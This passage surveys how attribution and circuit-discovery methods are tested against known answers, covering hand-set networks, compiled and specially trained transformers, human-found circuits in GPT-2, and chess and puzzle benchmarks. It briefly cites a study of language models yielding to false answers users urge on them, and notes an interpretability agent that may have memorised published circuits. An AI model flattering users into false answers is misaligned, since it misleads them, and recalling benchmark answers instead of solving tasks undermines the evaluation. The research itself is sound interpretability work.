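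This is still ablation, but the edited texts are fluent, so the classifier is less likely to react to a damaged sentence. But an edit may change more than the pattern, and the procedure can find only patterns that a language model generates and that can be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava recovered known biases in MNLI, such as its negation words, but nobody has a complete list of the cues in that dataset, so the number they missed is unknown. Planting some cues before running the procedure would give an estimate of how many it misses.

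## Networks whose weights are set by hand

A trained network may use only part of a planted cue, such as the square in the house-shaped motif of graph benchmarks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that designing the data cannot rule this out, because many networks can reach the same accuracy using different information. They therefore design the data and also set the network's weights by hand.

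Zhang and colleagues trained a network on just two images, one per class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner. The second had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right. The network classified both images correctly, even when given only the objects near the edge. Given only the central objects, it got one of the two right, which is chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it ignored the centre. This shows that a network can ignore part of the intended answer, but one difference is enough to tell two images apart, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with thousands of images.

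Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, think that setting the weights by hand takes less work than crafting a training set without misleading patterns, if such a set is possible at all. An ordinary program with known rules would be simpler still, but *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* points out that it can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs. Methods that use gradients or hidden layers need a real network.

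### A network that counts coloured pixels

AttributionLab's main task is to name the most common colour in an image, excluding the background. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background with the RGB value (20, 20, 20). About half the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour.

The network has to recognise exact colours. It can do this with ReLUs because colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The first step is to test whether a value $x$ is greater than $i$:

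$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

With $i = 4$, an input of 9 gives 5 − 4 = 1, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 4 gives 0. Two such tests make a detector for a single number $N$, and three detectors, one each for red, green and blue, make a detector for a colour:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

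For the orange (255, 127, 0), a matching pixel gives 3 − 2 = 1. A pixel of (255, 127, 1) matches in only two channels and gives 0.

Convolutional layers then count the detections of each colour. Weights of 1 throughout would be enough, but trained networks don't have such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also use uneven weights that add up to 1 over two layers. For example, two filters could weight a pixel by 0.3 and 0.7, and the next layer could add the results. Finally, a softmax function converts the four counts into probabilities.

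The correct attribution is 1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of the other three colours and 0 for the background. These values have the right signs, but their sizes match a pixel's effect on the colour counts better than its effect on the probabilities. Suppose the colours have 12, 10, 5 and 3 pixels. One more pixel of the second colour lowers the winner's probability by 15 percentage points, and one more pixel of the third lowers it by about 0.1. Both pixels have a correct attribution of −1, so a method that accurately reported this difference would be penalised.

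Zhang and colleagues also imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. They add channels that switch on for any colour other than the four and the background, and that feed into the counting layers through random connections.

### Baselines, signs and segments

To score a map, Zhang and colleagues scale its values $a_j$ to between −1 and 1 and compare them with the correct values $g_j$:

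$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, is at least 0.5.

Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, although the two colours look almost the same to a person. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope for each pixel by $x_i - x'_i$, the pixel's difference from the baseline. This difference is 0 for background pixels when the baseline is the true background colour, so their score is 0. When the baseline is black, the difference is 20, and their scores depend on the slope, which the random connections make unpredictable.

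The true baseline also reveals much of the correct explanation. In these images, every pixel that differs from the background is relevant, so a map of the differences from (20, 20, 20), made without the network, would have perfect precision if signs were ignored.

DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing differences from a baseline back through the network, found the relevant pixels in the colour task but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when signs were ignored and failed when positive and negative pixels were tested separately. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar mixture of signs on a photograph classified by VGG-16. The choice of baseline may partly explain the errors in the colour task, where they used the same black baseline that had made integrated gradients fail. In another of their tasks, with white pixels on a truly black background, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients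 and layer-wise relevance propagation were nearly perfect at finding the relevant pixels.

LIME first divides an image into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so its result depends on the software that draws the segments. LIME failed with one older algorithm, Felzenszwalb. With another, Quickshift, it passed at the lower threshold but failed at the stricter one of 0.6. With the newer Segment Anything Model (SAM), it passed at both.

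A known correct explanation can also be used to check tests that don't require one. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by F1 and by three such tests: deletion; insertion, which adds pixels to a blank image; and Sensitivity-N, which compares the effect of removing random groups of pixels with the sum of their scores. The table gives the reported rank correlations between these tests and F1.

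| Test | With random reactions to unfamiliar colours | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This supports the usual objection to ablation, but the exact values are doubtful. The rankings printed in the appendix give −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first column and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the second. The F1 ranking also counts only positive pixels in the first column but all relevant pixels in the second. With either set of values, agreement is lower in the first column.

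### Unit tests for single behaviours

Software engineers use unit tests to check one small behaviour of a program at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, do the same for attribution methods, pairing generated data with small hand-set networks. The behaviours include:

- Interaction: the weight of one feature depends on another. In a credit score, salary might count for more if the applicant is old.
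- Cancellation: one feature switches off the effect of another. A normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
- Discontinuity: the slope jumps although the output barely changes, as with ReLU(x − 100) near x = 100.
- Irrelevance: a feature adds the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For interaction and cancellation, the expected scores come from setting features to zero one at a time, and the table gives the mean squared error. Discontinuity has no expected scores, so its column shows how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. Each cell lists the hand-set networks first and networks trained on the same data second, and lower numbers are better.

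| Method | Interaction | Cancellation | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 1.9 / 96.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 1.9 / 17.9 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 2.1 / 4.7 |
| LIME | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 2.0 / 55.2 |

Every method did well on a plain weighted sum. On the hand-set networks, integrated gradients handled interaction perfectly but did poorly on cancellation, where sampled Shapley values did best. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, so its larger errors must come from how it estimates them.

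For moderate positive values of $x$, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 100c)$ outputs $3x$ when $c = 0$ and 0 when $c = 1$, so $c$ cancels $x$. To find the expected scores for $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, Lee and colleagues first set $c$ to 0. The output rises from 0 to 6, so $c$ gets a score of −6. They then set $x$ to 0 as well, and the output falls back to 0, so $x$ gets a score of 6.

At this input the ReLU is off, since 6 − 100 is negative, and it stays off along the whole line from the zero baseline. Gradient times input and integrated gradients therefore both give (0, 0), for a squared error of 36. Shapley values average over both orders of removal. Setting $x$ to 0 and then $c$ to 0 changes nothing at either step, so this order gives (0, 0). The other order gives (6, −6), so the average is (3, −3), for a squared error of 9.

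For the interaction test, Lee and colleagues remove the features in the opposite order. But cancellation is itself an interaction, in which $x$ has a weight of 3 or 0 depending on $c$. Under the interaction test's removal order, the expected scores in the same example would be (0, 0), so integrated gradients would be exactly right and Shapley values wrong. Much of the difference between the two columns may come from the order of removal. A good reason to prefer (6, −6) in the cancellation test is that (0, 0) hides two opposing effects that a doctor might need to know about.

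Lee and colleagues designed a test for features whose zero value matters, in which a heart rate of 0, for example, should get a nonzero score. But their formula scores a feature by setting it to 0 and recording the change, so a feature that is already 0 always gets a score of 0.

### A fault in a popular library

Lee and colleagues ran the methods with Captum, a widely used attribution library. In the irrelevance test on the hand-set networks, DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP builds, had an average error of 62.9, while the other methods had no error.

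DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the class scores before the softmax, then normalising by subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes. If a feature adds 5 to each of three class scores, its average is 5 and every normalised contribution is 0. Captum instead normalised contributions to the probabilities but not to the class scores. Switching to the class scores reduced the error to 0.99, and adding the normalisation reduced it to 0.

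With the same default settings, DeepLIFT's error on trained networks was only 0.002. A benchmark with only trained networks would probably not have revealed the fault.

### Same outputs, different explanations

Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs by hand and tested five attribution methods on them in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. Two of the networks detect whether a string contains any of four pairs of letters, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b". They classify every string identically, but one counts letters and pairs as it reads, while the other simulates an automaton, a machine that moves between a few fixed states.

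The explanations for the counting network and the automaton network were very different. In the string "aacb", the relevant letters are both a's and the b, but on the automaton network, plain gradients, gradient times input and relevance propagation highlighted only the last letter. Hao also deleted the highest-scoring letters one by one until no pair was left. With integrated gradients, this meant deleting 47.5% of the string on the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7%, and 94.9% on the automaton network, about the same as random deletion. The usual objection to ablation, that it creates invalid inputs, doesn't apply here because a string with a letter missing is still a valid string.

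The cancellation example shows that functions with identical outputs on the data can get different explanations. The function $3x(1 - c)$ gives the same outputs as the network above whenever $c$ is 0 or 1, but integrated gradients gives (3, −3) for it instead of (0, 0). The method also uses values such as $c = 0.5$, which never occur in the data and at which the two functions differ.

Brandt and colleagues built image classifiers that combine small patterns with AND, OR and NOT. Integrated gradients scored highest of 14 methods and gradient times input came second, partly because the correct explanation, as the study defines it, is itself a product of weights and pixel values wherever a pattern supports the class. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad had a precision of 0.70 on pixels that supported the class, but only 0.44 and 0.47 on pixels that counted against it. When an image belonged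 to a class because a pattern was absent, no method fully showed this.

### What hand-set weights leave out

A hand-set network may use a single unit for a calculation that training would usually spread over many, some of them redundant. Testing on hand-set networks can therefore make a method look worse than it is. In the cancellation test, integrated gradients had about a third as much error on trained networks as on hand-set ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained networks spread the conflict over many neurons, so some gradients remain. However, the trained networks made errors of their own, so the expected scores do not fit them exactly.

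Hao's network for matching brackets is a more extreme case. Its units are so saturated that all three gradient methods returned zeros for every input. Training relies on gradients, so a trained network is less likely to be this saturated. The counting network is more realistic, because earlier research found that LSTMs learn to count in a similar way.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and they did not test any hand-built transformers. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) has since added a hand-built vision transformer. Other researchers compile programs into transformer weights.

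Zhang and colleagues present AttributionLab as a sanity check and argue that a method that fails it can be unreliable elsewhere. Their definition requires a method to pass on every network of a given type. One failure therefore shows that the method does not work on all of them, but not how well it works on trained ones. They also say that their improvement to LIME carries over to real classifiers, because LIME's maps for VGG-16 and a vision transformer looked less noisy and closer to what people perceive when it used SAM. This suggests that the maps are plausible, but does not test whether they are faithful to what the classifiers compute.

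*BEAM* presents its tests as a way to evaluate methods before using them on real tasks, but Lee and colleagues say that results on hand-set networks may not represent real-world performance. Hao recommends scepticism towards attribution maps in general. Some methods worked on the counting network but failed on the automaton, and users usually don't know which of the two a trained network resembles.

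## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

Researchers mostly use hand-set networks to test input attribution. To test component attribution, they need to know which internal parts of a network carry out a task. In a transformer, these parts are usually attention heads and MLP blocks (small networks that process each position of a text separately). Each part reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own output to it, so any part can influence any later one. Researchers represent each possible influence as an edge in a graph. A circuit is the small subgraph that carries out the task.

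### Patching one edge at a time

Activation patching is a form of ablation that takes its replacement values from a second prompt. Suppose a language model reads "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave a drink to" and predicts "John". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Changing the second "Mary" to "John" gives a corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "Mary". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites the activation $e$ on one edge $E$ with its value from the corrupted prompt, and records the change in a measure $L$, such as the gap between the model's scores for the two names:

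$$\big|\,L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})\,\big|$$

An edge that carries only information common to both prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next, gets a score of zero. The corrupted prompt therefore determines what the score measures, much as the baseline does for integrated gradients.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and activation patching needs a separate run for each. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, attribution patching, assumes that $L$ changes in a straight line:

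$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Attribution patching is gradient times input with the change in activation in place of the input, and it also fails under saturation. In the earlier example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, patching $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but attribution patching predicts no change because the slope at 2 is zero. A version with integrated gradients uses the average slope between the two values, which is ½ here. Multiplying this by the change in $x$, −2, gives the correct change in output, −1.

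On a small model that completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates matched the measured effects only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$). *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components.

### Searching for the whole circuit

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works back from the output. At each component it patches one incoming edge and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H'$ the same subgraph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

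$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ leaves a smaller circuit. Attribution patching can't use the same measure, because the divergence is at its minimum before any edge changes, so every gradient is zero at that point.

When either of two edges is enough for the right answer, patching each one separately gives both a score of zero, just as leave-one-out does for OR. ACDC's deletions accumulate, so it deletes the first edge it tests and keeps the second, which has become necessary. The search order therefore determines which of the two edges ACDC recovers.

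Another method, subnetwork probing, uses gradient descent to train a mask over the model's components. The training objective favours masks that preserve the model's predictions while keeping few components. A later variant masks the edges between components instead.

### A program compiled into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues supplied the first widely used answer key for such methods. Their paper *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. This one computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x":

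```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line operates on each token separately, so it becomes an MLP block. The second selects the current position and all earlier ones, and the third averages `is_x` over them. The second and third lines together become one attention head, which attends equally to the selected positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
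|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The correct circuit consists of one MLP block and one attention head. The compiled model also has an attention layer before these two parts and an MLP block after them, because its layers must alternate, but the extra layers do nothing. A method that credits anything outside the circuit is wrong.

However, compiled models differ from trained ones in ways that can make the test too easy. Most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, and each program variable has its own dimension of the residual stream, whereas trained networks often pack several features into the same dimensions. When Conmy and colleagues used zeros as the replacement values, ACDC recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly at any threshold. Zeroing a part whose output is already zero changes nothing, so this success is little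 evidence that ACDC works on models whose unused parts are active. When they used values from corrupted inputs instead, ACDC did poorly on both models.

Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar. They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a compressed version of the residual stream. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, while the compressed model seemed to store the target position as a single number, so the program no longer described the model exactly.

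### Training a network to follow the program

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a kind of training that rewards a network for computing its answers in a prescribed way. It uses interchange interventions, which run a model on a base input $b$ but set one variable to the value it would have for a source input $s$. The designer first aligns each variable $V^H$ of the program $M^H$ with a set of components $\Pi(V^H)$ in the network $M^L$. Training then penalises differences between the two after the same swap:

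$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}\big(M^H, b, s, V^H\big),\ \mathrm{IntInv}\big(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H)\big)\Big)$$

For example, with the base input "x a c x" and the source input "a a a a", swapping `is_x` makes the program output all zeros. The network must also output all zeros when the researcher swaps the output of the MLP block aligned with `is_x`.

This loss does not test the components that have no counterpart in the program. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the program $3x + 2$ and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the aligned node outputs $3x + 2$, the other two output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping in the aligned node's source value gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as in the program. The network is also correct on every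 input when nothing is swapped. But swapping the node that outputs $x$ gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 when the correct output is 5, so a node outside the supposed circuit affects the output.

Their stricter version of the training adds a loss for each unaligned component $V^L$:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}\big(M^L, b, s, V^L\big)\Big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. In the example, a squared-error loss would be $(5 - 8)^2 = 9$, which pushes the network to stop using the second node. A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

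Gupta and colleagues used this method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers. They trained 85 of them to follow Tracr programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam by keyword. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers proposed for IOI in GPT-2.

The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based models. In these, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs and usually none. In models trained without the strictness loss, some components outside the circuit had large effects. However, in the model that copies its input, one component listed in the circuit had no measurable effect, so a method could score lower for correctly leaving it out.

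Training doesn't always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to 30 more programs and kept only the 8 models that passed its check.

### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues scored five methods by AUROC over edges. The table compares four of them with ACDC. The last column is the probability that a random ACDC score is higher than a random score from the other method, with ties counting as half.

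| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

Plain attribution patching did worst. The version with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC, although 16 models are too few to show that the two are equally good. The result for edge-level probing is weak, since it would not remain significant after correcting for the ten pairs of methods compared. On a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC.

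ACDC clearly beat node-level probing, partly because of how the methods were scored. Node-level probing selects components, and Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever both of its ends were selected. Two heads can belong to the same circuit without passing anything to each other, so this rule adds false edges. Edge-level probing avoids this problem and came much closer to ACDC.

Gupta and colleagues suggest another reason why gradient-based methods did poorly. They found that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. On the classification tasks, attribution patching used cross-entropy loss, whose slope with respect to the correct answer's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. At $p = 0.999$, the slope is only −0.001. Shrinking all gradients equally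 wouldn't change the ranking of edges, since dividing every score by 1,000 keeps the same order. The ranking can change if gradients shrink more for some edges than for others, as in the flat part of the ReLU example. Integrated gradients did well, which fits this explanation because that method also measures slopes away from the flat region.

Plain attribution patching might therefore do better on ordinary models. When Syed and colleagues tested it against circuits that people had found in real models, it beat ACDC on two of three tasks. That reversal could come from the models' gradients or from errors in the human-found circuits, and these experiments can't show which. But the findings of Kramár and colleagues suggest that InterpBench's training is not the only reason attribution patching misses components.

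In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy of both versions of attribution patching on InterpBench with a sparse regression on recorded activations, without intervening on the model. This may be a real advance, but the strictness loss can leave unaligned components nearly constant across inputs, so a method could score well by picking the components whose activity varies. Ranking components by variance alone would be a useful control, like the edge detector in the tetromino tests.

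Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise circuit edges using 25 models with known circuits. On 16 other models, its median AUROC was 0.946. The network may have learned general properties of circuits, or only traces of the training that built the circuits into these models. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with built-in circuits.

### How realistic and how exact the models are

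Gupta and colleagues compared their strictly trained models with Tracr's and with transformers of the same size trained normally on the same task. For the program that computes the share of "x" tokens, the KL divergence between the weight distributions was 6.87 for the Tracr and normally trained models, and 0.16 for the strictly and normally trained models.

They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model at a range of thresholds, ablated the components it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation between the strictly trained models' accuracy and the ordinary models' accuracy was 0.80. For Tracr's models, the correlation with the ordinary models' accuracy was 0.57.

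This is good evidence that the models are more realistic than Tracr's. However, neither comparison measures gradients, which Gupta and colleagues suspect of distorting their results. The ordinary models in the check are also tiny and perform a single task, so the check doesn't test resemblance to a language model. Even the IOI model in InterpBench has only 6 layers with 4 heads each.

The circuits look less exact under other kinds of ablation. Setting components outside the circuit to zero, one at a time, often changed the model's output. The worst case was a model that subtracts the share of closing brackets so far from the share of opening ones. Zeroing the median outside component in that model changed 75% of outputs by at least 0.05, and zeroing one of them changed every output.

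One explanation is that the strictness loss allows an unaligned component to contribute a constant. In the $3x + 2$ example, the aligned node could output $3x$ while another node always outputs 2. Swapping the second node's output between inputs changes nothing, but setting it to zero lowers every answer by 2. Whether the node belongs in the circuit depends on whether the circuit should include everything the output needs or only the parts that respond to the input. The usual objection to zero ablation is that a component may never output zero in normal use.

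Constant contributions can't explain all of these results, because Gupta and colleagues also ran a test that leaves them unchanged, replacing all outside components at once with their average activations. The 14 classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy, but the model for the share of "x" tokens produced no outputs within 0.05 of the correct value. It produced 84% within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. The replacement may have put the model in an unusual state, or the outside components may back each other up, so that they matter jointly even though each hardly matters alone. For most of the 70 models outside the main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues changed the training to swap a random half of the unaligned components together, which discourages such backups.

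They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis and argue that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That claim is too strong if only the benchmark's models have the small gradients. Lindner and colleagues make the opposite point about compiled models, that a method might depend on properties that only real models have.

### Circuits that people found as the answer key

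The alternative is to use circuits that researchers worked out by hand in real language models. The best known is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 1,041 edges in the version Conmy and colleagues used. They warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping a component changed GPT-2's answer on 10,000 IOI prompts. The average was 2.8% for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. They excluded the first layer's MLP block, which the published circuit leaves out even though swapping it changed 99.9% of answers. In InterpBench's IOI model, swapping a circuit component changed between 48% and 100% of answers. GPT-2 may spread the computation over redundant components, which would make its circuit much harder to find than one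 that training has concentrated in a few components.

A circuit can closely match one found by humans and still fail at the task, because a few missing edges can disable it. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest circuit from attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the human-found IOI components reproduced none of the model's performance on the task. For a task about predicting plausible years, the corresponding circuit reproduced 51% of the model's performance.

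People also describe what each component does, and these descriptions can be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. An automated system that described this head accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

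Systems under test may also have memorised published circuits. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuit components by running experiments. When they simply asked the model about the IOI circuit, it listed the components by layer and head number. The agent's explanations became much worse when the researchers added enough noise to its experimental results, so it didn't rely on memory alone. Still, a good score on this task is weak evidence that such an agent could explain an unknown circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead adds descriptions of each component's role to InterpBench, partly because the benchmark's varied tasks make memorisation less likely.

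Replacing the human experts with an automatic method doesn't produce a reliable key either. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using attribution patching with integrated gradients and a related method based on layer-wise relevance propagation. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Ablating the circuit it found for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. These circuits shared many MLP blocks that matter for nearly everything the model does, so agreement with such a key may show only that a method has found those blocks.

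Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that several different circuits can preserve the same behaviour. They compared the most important attention heads of two models trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. The overlap was high when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

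Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that also covers ordinary language models, includes one model trained by InterpBench's method to measure precision and recall.

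## Puzzles and synthetic questions with a known solution

Gupta and colleagues know the circuits in InterpBench because they trained the models to contain them. Puzzles let researchers test attribution methods on models that weren't built for such tests, because a program or an expert can check the solution. But a correct solution doesn't show how the model reached it.

Suppose three neighbours live in a row of houses numbered from left to right. Clue 1 is that Ann lives in house 1, and clue 2 is that Bo lives directly to the left of Cy, so the only solution is Ann, Bo, Cy. If a language model rejects the claim that Cy lives in house 1, it may have used clue 1, because Ann already lives there, or clue 2, because nobody lives to the left of house 1. Erasing only one of the clues leaves the claim false, as in the OR example. An answer key that lists only clue 1 would be wrong for a model that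 used clue 2.

A program can compute how many clues a solver must combine to refute a claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) does this for false answers that a user urges on a language model. If $C$ is the set of clues and $a$ the false claim, the number is

$$\min\nolimits_k(a) = \min\{\,|S| : S \subseteq C,\ S \cup \{a\} \text{ is unsatisfiable}\,\}$$

The number is 1 in the example, and either of two clues achieves it. Two separate solvers agreed on the number for all 6,854 claims checked, so the computation is reliable. But *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* points out that the number describes the claim and does not count the steps a model takes.

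Other recent studies of puzzle-solving models use different evidence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes 564 logic-grid puzzles, but evaluates its attributions to reasoning steps by ablation. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) turns written solutions into graphs of claims and deductions, which recovers the reasoning in the text, but this may differ from what the network computed. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that solves 97.5% of Sudoku grids. It divides the model's output scores among attention heads and MLP blocks, but the rules of Sudoku determine only the digit in each cell, not which head should supply it.

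### Chess pieces that experts marked

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced SARFA, a method that scores each piece on a chessboard by removing it and asking the engine to value every move again. It turns the values into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax. If $\Delta p$ is the fall in the chosen move's share and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the relative values of the other moves change, the piece's score is

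$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 2 and two alternatives each have a value of 1. Removing a knight lowers the chosen move's value to 0 and doesn't change the others. The chosen move's share falls from 0.58 to 0.16, and the knight scores 0.59. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 9, so the shares don't change and the queen scores 0. An older method that records only the drop in the chosen move's value would give the queen 9 and the knight 2.

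Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles with one correct move each. Three strong players marked the pieces that matter for each move, and the answer key lists the pieces chosen by majority vote. SARFA's scores for the engine Stockfish had an AUROC of 0.92 against this key, higher than those of two older methods.

In a separate study, 40 club-level players tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map.

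| Shown with the puzzle | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67 seconds |
| Older method, change across all moves | 40.84% | 71 seconds |
| Older method, drop in the chosen move's value | 24.60% | 102 seconds |

Puri and colleagues describe the last method's maps as slightly better than no maps, which contradicts their own figures. Both older methods seem to have misled the players.

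Neither study shows that SARFA describes Stockfish faithfully. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that the expert lists measure agreement with human reasoning. A grandmaster who had never run Stockfish could draw maps that matched the lists almost perfectly and helped players just as much. The lists would also be the same for any engine that found the right moves, however it found them.

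SARFA's maps depend on the engine's responses, but its formula favours the pieces a person would mention. In one position, Stockfish moved a bishop to b6. Removing a black pawn would not have changed the value of that move, but would have made a different bishop move more attractive. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant and want it to score low. Yet Stockfish plays the move with the highest value, so a pawn that lowers the value of an alternative can be part of the reason for its choice. SARFA also can't score empty squares or kings, and because it removes pieces one at a time, it can miss two pieces that do the same job.

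Huber and colleagues tested SARFA's faithfulness on networks that play Atari games with an insertion test, which uncovers the highest-ranked pixels first and records how strongly the network prefers its original action. On Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.06 for random maps. When they were random noise, SARFA scored −0.74, below the −0.22 of random maps. Using noise inside SARFA as well raised its score on the noise test to 1.12, but lowered its score on the black test to about the level of random maps. SARFA's maps therefore show how the network reacts to one particular way of hiding pixels.

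Knowing a good strategy can also lead people to see it in a saliency map. In the game Breakout, players can score well by opening a tunnel through a wall of bricks. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, show a map that highlights a tunnel, which suggests that the network had learned to aim at it. When they mirrored the scene, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel. They also collected 46 claims that other researchers had made about game-playing networks from saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three.

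### When a network finds the solution and plays something else

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the transformer-based chess engine Leela Chess Zero would choose if the layers after a given point contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

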